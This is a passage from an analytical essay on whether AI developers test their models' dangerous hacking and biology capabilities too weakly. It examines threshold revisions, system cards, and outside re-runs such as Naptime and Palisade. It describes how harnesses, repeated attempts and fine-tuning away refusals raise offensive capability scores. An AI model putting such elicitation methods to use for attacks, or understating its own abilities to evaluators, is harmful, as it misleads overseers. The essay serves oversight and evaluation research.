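The change weakens both protection and the motive for weak testing. In the earlier worked example, crossing a threshold cost the developer $100m, and strong testing raised its expected costs by $42m. If crossing costs only $10m, strong testing raises them by 0.4 × $10m + $2m, or $6m. Anthropic can now publish an alarming result without pausing. Williams and Freund worry about this because a report of high risk will draw less attention than a pause would have. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they still prefer candour to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

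### Moving the threshold instead of the score

A developer can stay below a threshold by raising it instead of testing weakly. In the earlier table, a model that solved 52% of tasks with seven attempts crossed a threshold of 50%. If the developer raised the threshold to 60%, the same model would fall below it without any change in the testing.

Companies have often changed their thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and began using it to prompt further tests instead. Anthropic said the levels it had first chosen didn't justify the stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.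 OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, including limits on political campaigning with its products.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Awkwardly, Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later and kept only the much higher one for a doubling in the pace of progress. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic did much of this work anyway, because it had by then promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

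Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists across the whole development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new wording looks harder to satisfy. The following month, Anthropic made a close decision that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold.

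In July Anthropic also narrowed the research threshold. Suppose that other causes would have slowed AI progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. On Anthropic's scale the tools have doubled the pace, since nine is three squared, but the threshold would not be crossed because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, and it wants the threshold to apply to runaway acceleration.

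Not every revision lowered the company's obligations. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. An honest company could also give a reason for each change. But moving a threshold can have the same effect as a weak test, so showing that a developer tests thoroughly wouldn't by itself show that its verdicts are sound. A moved threshold is at least easier to detect, because Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and a list of changes, while a small token budget may leave no public trace. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell this from sensible adaptation when a company publishes no such list.

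### What policies and laws require of the tests

Anthropic's first policy required it to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety margin to allow for future growth in ability. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements in October 2024 because specific methods might go out of date. One requirement was that testers match the effort Anthropic expected from attackers. The current version has neither the 1% figure nor the requirement to match attackers, and it mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations and results.

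Some tests had been weak even under the old number. When Anthropic made the 2024 change, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late to give its teams time to improve elicitation. It thought its rule requiring tests every three months had encouraged hurried work, so it extended the interval to six months.

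OpenAI's framework aims for tests that approximate what a capable adversary could get out of the model, but it doesn't set a budget or a number of attempts. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the system cards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. It mentions computing budgets, harnesses, tools and fine-tuning as ways to do this. The code also covers hacking and harmful manipulation, so a signatory can't avoid testing for these by leaving them out of its own policy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

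Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. For a company with $20bn in revenue, the maximum would be $600m. Regulators would still have to show that a test fell below the state of the art, which experts could dispute.

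American state laws require openness but let the company decide how much effort to put into testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1m per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

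Neither law makes a weak test illegal if the company describes it truthfully. A $1m fine is also small compared with the $42m that strong testing cost the developer in the worked example. California also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

### Which hazards are expensive

A high hacking score has led to tighter isolation, more monitoring and delayed research at OpenAI, but it triggers no threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. If such burdens are why developers test weakly, OpenAI has a stronger reason than Anthropic to test weakly for hacking, unless publicity or sales to defenders make up for them.

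A high hazard score in biology now adds less to Anthropic's obligations than it appears to. When a model first crossed a biology threshold, Anthropic had to build filters and improve its security, but it would keep both whatever its next model scored. Crossing the threshold for novel weapons would require Anthropic to filter more kinds of request, which would probably inconvenience some legitimate scientists, but would not commit it to the security against state attackers that it recommends for the industry.

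A high score for automated research could burden a developer the most, because this is the only threshold at which Anthropic still promises to delay. The promise depends on what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know what that is. OpenAI's own framework imposes no obligations for a high manipulation score, so any obligation would come mainly from the European code.

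The incentive to get a low score should therefore be strongest just before a company first crosses a threshold that requires safeguards it hasn't built yet. Once it has built them, another high score for the same hazard adds little to its costs.

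## What developers' own reports show about their test effort

System cards are the main public evidence of how hard developers test for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, searched the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for signs of weak testing. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he complains that the companies elicit too little of their models' dangerous capabilities and rarely explain why their scores show that a model is safe. He calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies disclose too little for a systematic analysis. The examples can therefore show that weak testing happens, but not how common it is.

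### Scores that changed with the tester or the counting

For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 (a nickname for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on some of the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, which METR built. The model scored 0.21, where 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching an expert's solution. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the improvement between the two models.

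Anthropic wrote that "the scores we measure are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", but Stein-Perlman complains that it didn't explain why. He assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may be a good reason. Different time limits, hardware or ways of combining attempts could each explain part of the gap. But unless the two organisations graded the tasks differently, METR's higher score means Sonnet 3.6 had more ability than Anthropic measured. Stein-Perlman doesn't claim that this score would have put the model over a capability threshold.

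Google DeepMind corrected one of its own hazard scores upward, with no outside tester involved. It first gave its model one attempt at each task in its only AI research test and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later counted several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. For comparison, a model that solved every task in 15% of attempts would need eight independent attempts at each to solve about 73% of them. The correction counts against the view that developers always prefer low hazard scores, but anyone who relied on the first score would have thought the model much weaker than it was.

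Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It had once planned to give models ten attempts at such tasks and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that someone could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher without much trouble. By 2025 it was counting only one attempt. In the earlier hypothetical example, that change alone takes a model with a 10% success rate from above a 50% threshold to well below it. Stein-Perlman agrees with Anthropic's original reasoning and adds that real users can often try several times and keep the best output.

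### How many attempts OpenAI allowed o3

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI also allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in April 2025, largely supports his claim. But OpenAI allowed many more attempts in its hacking tests, which included "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

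| Test | What OpenAI counted | Best result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, professional level | Any success in 12 attempts | 59% |
| Attacks on two simulated networks, without help | Any success in 12 attempts | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | One attempt, averaged over four tries | 71% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming tasks) | One attempt, averaged over three runs | 55% |
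| PaperBench (repeating published AI research) | One attempt | 18% |

OpenAI says it counted one attempt on SWE-bench Verified because a real software engineer has to make a change without seeing the tests that will check it. But a hacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked, so the difference in attempts between these two tests is defensible. SWE-bench Verified is also a general benchmark that developers have widely advertised, although OpenAI used it here to look for signs that a model could improve AI systems. Counting one attempt lowered a score that helps sell the model as well as measure its hazards, so it's hard to see the choice as a trick to make the model look safe.

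A single attempt on PaperBench is harder to defend, because a company that used AI to automate its research could run several copies of the model and keep the best result. o3's score is also odd. It was lower than the scores of o4-mini (24%) and the older o1 (23%), although o3 beat o4-mini on the hacking challenges and at reproducing OpenAI's own code changes. The set-up may have suited o3 badly, but OpenAI offers no explanation.

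OpenAI acknowledges that its o4-mini models lost marks on part of SWE-Lancer because they didn't submit answers in the right format, and says more elicitation might help. A paying customer would fix this fault, so it is a plain case of under-elicitation. But because OpenAI disclosed the problem, it looks more like unfinished work than an attempt to hide what the models could do.

Some choices that lower a score also remove a source of error. OpenAI reported capture-the-flag results only from runs without web browsing, because a model that can browse may find published solutions. Any real attacker would have web access, but counting runs with browsing could have made the model look like a better hacker than it was.

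The system card supports Stein-Perlman's account of o3's biology results only in part. He writes that on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Whether that is true depends on which experts one compares it with:

- On questions about virology experiments, o3 beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about practical know-how, it beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but not the 80% that experts reached by taking their most common answer.
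- On ProtocolQA, where the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, no version reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. Only a version with browsing and no refusals beat the median expert, at 42%.

In a later review of OpenAI's work, METR (2025) also treated ProtocolQA as the one biology test on which o3 had not outscored the experts. OpenAI therefore had some evidence for placing o3 below its "High" threshold. It called its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but didn't specify what result would have put them above that threshold.

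### High scores and unclear verdicts

A developer can test well, get a high score, and still conclude that the model is safe. Stein-Perlman gives several examples where the developer doesn't explain its reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks but gave no numbers, although Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three. When it tested Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one of its biology tests was too easy to rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it placed the new models below that test's threshold without repeating the warning.

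Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they answered a harder version of the virology test. Still, readers could not tell from DeepMind's chart that the model was near expert level.

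These are not cases of under-elicitation, but an unexplained verdict, like a vague policy, makes a high score less burdensome.

Statistical standards leave similar room for judgement. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks involved in making a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that these gains weren't statistically significant. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, objected that OpenAI had set too strict a standard by correcting for the number of comparisons it made.

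Such a correction guards against false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real effect. A researcher who makes ten comparisons might accept only a 0.5% risk of a fluke in each, instead of the usual 5%. Suppose GPT-4 truly adds 0.88 points, and each group has 25 experts whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). The study would then detect the gain about 34% of the time at the 5% threshold and about 11% of the time at the 0.5% threshold. Scientists usually worry most about false alarms, but a safety tester has more reason to worry about misses. A larger study would have reduced both risks.

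Trials with human participants remained rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Anthropic's contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. With eight to ten people in a group, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. Most developers relied more on automatically graded questions, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch thinks models quickly reach near-maximum scores on such questions, and that it is uncertain what the results imply about real risk.

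The companies soon stopped relying on low biology scores for their best models. Stein-Perlman noted that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Three months earlier, by his account, AI companies were claiming that their models had none. The companies then had to argue that their safeguards worked, and the exact score mattered less.

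### The o1 checkpoint

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it published a system card with hazard test results from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. Readers noticed that o1 often seemed to do worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he discovered that the earlier checkpoint was the reason only after drafting a review of the results. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and got no substantive reply in the two days before he published.

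An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. When a critic asked why OpenAI didn't repeat the tests, Roon answered that fast progress forced the company to write more and more of these reports, and that it meant its hazard tests to "certify that models are not dangerous" rather than to be "strict capability evaluations for showcasing".

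This is about as close as any published statement comes to confirming the suspicion that developers try harder when they want to impress. It is also a strange way to reason about safety. Certifying a model as safe should take more effort than showcasing it, because certification requires knowing the best result anyone could get, while a showcase needs only one good result. A checkpoint that struggles with instructions is a particularly poor choice for certification.

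The remark is still weak evidence of a motive. It was one employee's post on social media, and he gave haste as the reason. OpenAI also said in the system card that it aimed to test the worst known case and that its results were only a lower bound. Its later behaviour fits neglect better than a wish for low scores. Four months afterwards, it tested o3 checkpoints throughout training and then reran its automated tests on the versions it intended to launch.

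The o1 case also shows how much the difficulty of elicitation alone can lower a score. METR, which had no model to sell, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 before release. Adapting the harness to the model raised its performance considerably, but METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, such as incorrect tool use. METR didn't know what tool format OpenAI had used in training.

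Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts and 70% of its failures are spurious, so that spurious failures make up 42% of all attempts. If a better harness turned half of them into successes, the success rate would rise to 61%. Mowshowitz suspected that similar failures had lowered OpenAI's own scores for hacking and autonomy, and OpenAI rated o1 as low risk in both. He thought that o1 might deserve a medium rating in one of them but would have been surprised by a high one. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day hide the risk of a model that did deserve a high rating.

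### What the reports leave out

Reed and colleagues' October 2025 comparison is more systematic than Stein-Perlman's review, but it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It uses STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests that all three researchers had helped write. STREAM's 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, cover the threat a test addresses, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, human results for comparison, and the developer's conclusions.

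Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in their overall count, at least one report met 16 in full or in part, and only eight in full. Individual tests met a smaller share. Counting criteria met at least in part, OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

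None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included full details of elicitation, example questions, and a concrete statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably disclosed less.

A test's format can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both got 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress between the two models. When SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. The easier version hid this difference, but it also gave both models higher scores, so a developer that simply wanted low hazard scores would have preferred the harder one.

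Reed and colleagues graded what companies disclosed, which may understate how hard they worked. A company may try a dozen harnesses and mention one, or share its methods privately with a government institute. A detailed report could also describe a weak test. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since instructions for getting the most out of a model in biology could help an attacker. For such cases, STREAM accepts the word of an outside party who has seen the details.

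Without the missing details, readers also can't compare how much staff time and computing went into hazard evaluations and general benchmarks. Even that comparison would show only a difference in effort. Showing motive would require other evidence, such as internal messages about why a team stopped testing when it did.

### Training a model to do its worst

Most of the tests above used an ordinary model or a helpful-only one, without task-specific fine-tuning. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI employee, reports that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks. Adler praises the commitment but found limited public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. Anthropic's 2026 tests of helpful-only versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't substitute for such testing, because a model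 that has stopped refusing hasn't necessarily been trained on the task.

One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because users keep building better harnesses. Adler largely agreed, but said that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the early plans for hazard evaluations, recalled warning in 2022 that the evaluations would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. Colleagues had assured him that it would be added eventually.

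OpenAI published a test of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and strong technical skills, but not enough of either to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's best methods.

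OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it several sets of expert questions. They also had o3 insert mistakes into real laboratory procedures to train gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

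The biology training made a large difference. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts. But the trained version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four in-house tests and below o3 on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

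The hacking training achieved little. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, including training on another model's successful runs, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

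OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach the High threshold for biology or hacking. OpenAI had an obvious reason to hope for low scores because it wanted to release the model, but it tested far more aggressively than it had to. This is the best evidence in the published reports that developers don't always test their own models leniently.

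Wallace and colleagues list the test's limits. Their training sets were fairly small, their harnesses were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. The verdict also depends on the comparison with o3. If OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below the High threshold, doing no better than o3 is less reassuring.

### What METR could and couldn't check

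OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its plans for gpt-oss. It explained that it wanted them to criticise the method instead of repeating the work because the training was expensive. METR saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI followed five of the seven suggestions about elicitation but only two of the six about additional tests. The practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures was a response to one of METR's requests. METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of that test had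 overstated rather than understated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

OpenAI didn't fully meet one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it considers test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", or standards fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

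METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. METR could examine how OpenAI had trained and tested gpt-oss, but not what score would have led OpenAI to rate the model High.

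## Outside re-runs that found stronger hacking ability

METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. Other outsiders have re-tested models without asking the developer, mostly for hacking ability, for which several benchmarks are public. In the best-known cases, they got far higher scores than the original testers. But some changed the model or the tasks as well as the effort put into testing, so their headline scores don't measure the effect of elicitation alone.

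### Naptime and Meta's tests

In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) asked models to exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines, most of them generated at random so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Every model did badly. Most scored zero on buffer overflows, where an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, overwriting other parts of its memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make much difference to hacking or to defence against it.

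Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, objected that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Meta had shown the model the whole program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format, without letting it reason in writing or try anything out. Project Zero's Naptime harness let the model reason at length, look through the code, run scripts and watch the program run, for up to 16 steps. It also allowed up to 20 separate attempts and automatically checked whether any had succeeded.

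Glazunov and Brand also repeated the tests with Meta's prompt and extra attempts, so readers can separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the extra attempts. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (1.00 is a perfect score).

| Test | Attempts | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
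| Memory corruption, corrected version | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, corrected version | 10 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Memory corruption, corrected version | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Meta had measured 0.05 for this model on buffer overflow, close to the 0.02 in Google's repeat. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score only to 0.20. The model fully solved none of the tasks and got half marks on 40% of them for overwriting memory without producing the required value. Naptime's scores came from the same model on the same tasks, so this is a clear case of severe under-elicitation, and the harness mattered far more than the number of attempts.

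The results of the memory corruption tests, which cover a wider range of flaws, are less clear. Google's headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.16 in Meta's test, so the 0.24 presumably belonged to another model. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt to 0.32. After they found and removed an easy crash that Meta hadn't intended to include in some of the programs, Naptime raised the 20-attempt score from 0.32 to 0.55. On a single attempt, Naptime barely helped GPT-4 Turbo and lowered the score of Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22.

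Smaller models gained little from Naptime at first. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 0.26 on buffer overflow with 20 attempts. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a flaw and exploit it, the score rose to 0.72, so their first attempt had also under-elicited the model.

Neglect or difficulty explains this case better than motive. Meta tested rivals' models as well as its own, and it had no obvious reason to hide a competitor's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was among the best on these tasks despite its low score. A sceptic could reply that Meta was releasing Llama 3 for anyone to download at the same time, and that a test every model fails makes such a release look safe. However, Meta published the code for its tests, which let Google find the fault quickly. A fixed prompt that demands an immediate answer is also an ordinary choice for a benchmark meant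 to compare many models.

Google had its own interests, since Project Zero was building Naptime to automate part of its work and Google competes with both Meta and OpenAI. But Google reported the highest buffer overflow score for OpenAI's model, and Glazunov and Brand warned that such tools needed substantial progress before they could help much in daily security research.

### Palisade and Google DeepMind's test

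In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 tasks (just under 30%) in InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the largest Gemini model only marginally outperformed Salesforce's open-source Lemur-70B-Chat. Google had already written in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the models, that they could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

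That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. They worked at Palisade Research, which studies how well AI systems can hack. Their harness gave the model more turns, a fuller record of its earlier actions, more tools, and explicit steps for reasoning and planning. They also allowed five attempts at each task. But they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning. Both models were newer than Gemini 1.0, so the difference between 30% and 95% could come from better models as well as better elicitation.

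Palisade's other runs help separate the two. In the benchmark's original, simple set-up, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt, about the same share as DeepMind's model. With ten attempts, it solved 43. In Palisade's final set-up, with GPT-4o doing its own planning, it solved 79. Better elicitation therefore helped the same model solve 53 more tasks, and extra attempts probably account for about a third of that gain.

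No single improvement explains the rest. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from the final set-up one at a time, the model did worst without the feature that kept its commands and answers in the correct format, solving eight fewer tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller version reduced the total by ten. Much of the work was therefore ordinary engineering, and it took Palisade only about five weeks.

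Palisade never ran Gemini 1.0, so it is still uncertain how much DeepMind underestimated that model. Some models in Naptime gained very little from a better harness, and Gemini 1.0 might have been similar. But Turtayev and colleagues point out that DeepMind had found that its agents often knew the right next step but didn't rank it first. More attempts would probably have helped with that.

The two sets of tasks were nearly the same. Turtayev and colleagues write that DeepMind left out the same tasks they did, plus seven more, which would leave 78 tasks instead of the 81 they report for it. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even if Palisade had solved all seven extra tasks, it would have solved 74 of the remaining 78, or 95%.

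Memorised answers are a bigger worry, since the challenges were public. Palisade's agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different task, and when the researchers told it to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. They think most of the nine were easy, but suspect that OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark. This might help to explain why OpenAI's models started ahead of Google's, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o improved so much, because that model had the same training in both set-ups.

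Palisade doesn't sell models, but it argues for stronger tests of dangerous abilities, and a finding that earlier testers missed something supports that argument.

### When Palisade under-elicited its own agents

Palisade then invited other people to do the elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two March 2025 competitions between AI agents and human teams. No developer had published a score on these challenges, so the competitions weren't re-evaluations, but they tested how well Palisade itself could predict what models could do.

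The AI vs. Humans competition had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade set the difficulty so that the kind of agent that had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entrants solved 19. The best AI entrant ranked 20th among 403 registered teams.

Spending more time on an agent didn't clearly improve its score. One team spent about 500 hours building its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 challenges. Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding assistant, also solved 19 after Palisade gave it a suitable prompt. All three nearly reached the maximum score, so a harder competition might have revealed differences between them.

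Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was harder. The best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness couldn't interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. About 20 challenges didn't require this, so the missing feature is probably only part of the explanation. Palisade wanted high scores and had recently published a paper about getting them, so its poor result is good evidence that under-elicitation can happen without anyone wanting to hide what a model can do.

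The competitions also give a small clue about developers' motives. Palisade invited two frontier AI developers, and one entered under the team name FCT, solving 19 challenges in AI vs. Humans. So at least one developer was willing to let its agent compete at hacking in public, though under a name that doesn't identify the company. Palisade had expected security start-ups to enter for the publicity, but none of the nine it invited did.

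The results of the winning agent, CAI, call for some caution. Petrov and Volkov describe the AI vs. Humans entrants as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers, describes a "mostly autonomous" set-up with minimal human supervision. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the security company Alias Robotics used CAI's results at five events to argue that well-engineered agents had solved this style of competition, though CAI had solved under a third of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse, the largest of the five.

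### GPT-5 in three different tests

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a more recent case. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main reasoning version was about as good at hacking as o3. OpenAI ran it on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks, and counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The model couldn't break into any of the networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 didn't meet its High threshold for hacking, but warned that the capture-the-flag scores were likely lower bounds, because a better harness or elicitation could raise them substantially.

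Two details suggest that OpenAI hadn't found the model's best performance. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did better on the networks than the main one, which OpenAI thought was probably because the larger model typically did less work before finishing. OpenAI also doesn't describe trying to make the larger model work for longer, as a tester looking for its maximum ability would.

The number of trials also mattered. An earlier OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, failed at one of the networks in all 16 trials, but succeeded once when OpenAI increased the number to 30. The score for each network is the chance that 12 randomly picked trials include at least one success, so a single lucky run raised the system's score on that network from 0% to 40%.

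OpenAI also commissioned tests from Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. GPT-5 solved 17 of the company's 18 easy challenges, 8 of its 14 medium ones and none of its 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs found a clear improvement over o3, which had failed several of the challenges GPT-5 solved, but concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular explains in its own account that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but dismissed it as unlikely to work or tried something simpler instead. This made it unreliable as a hacking tool. A harness that pushed the model to pursue the approaches it identified might have prevented some of these failures.

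Eight days after the launch, XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems), announced much stronger results. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that their agent's success rate on a private benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when GPT-5 replaced a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. In a separate trial on live websites and services, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

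XBOW changed the model and kept its harness, the reverse of what Naptime did, so the rise from 55% to 79% doesn't measure how much OpenAI had underestimated GPT-5. XBOW published no score for GPT-5 outside its own system, and it compared GPT-5 with other companies' models instead of with o3. De Moor and Ziegler write that they aren't disputing OpenAI's assessment, and they quote its warning about lower bounds.

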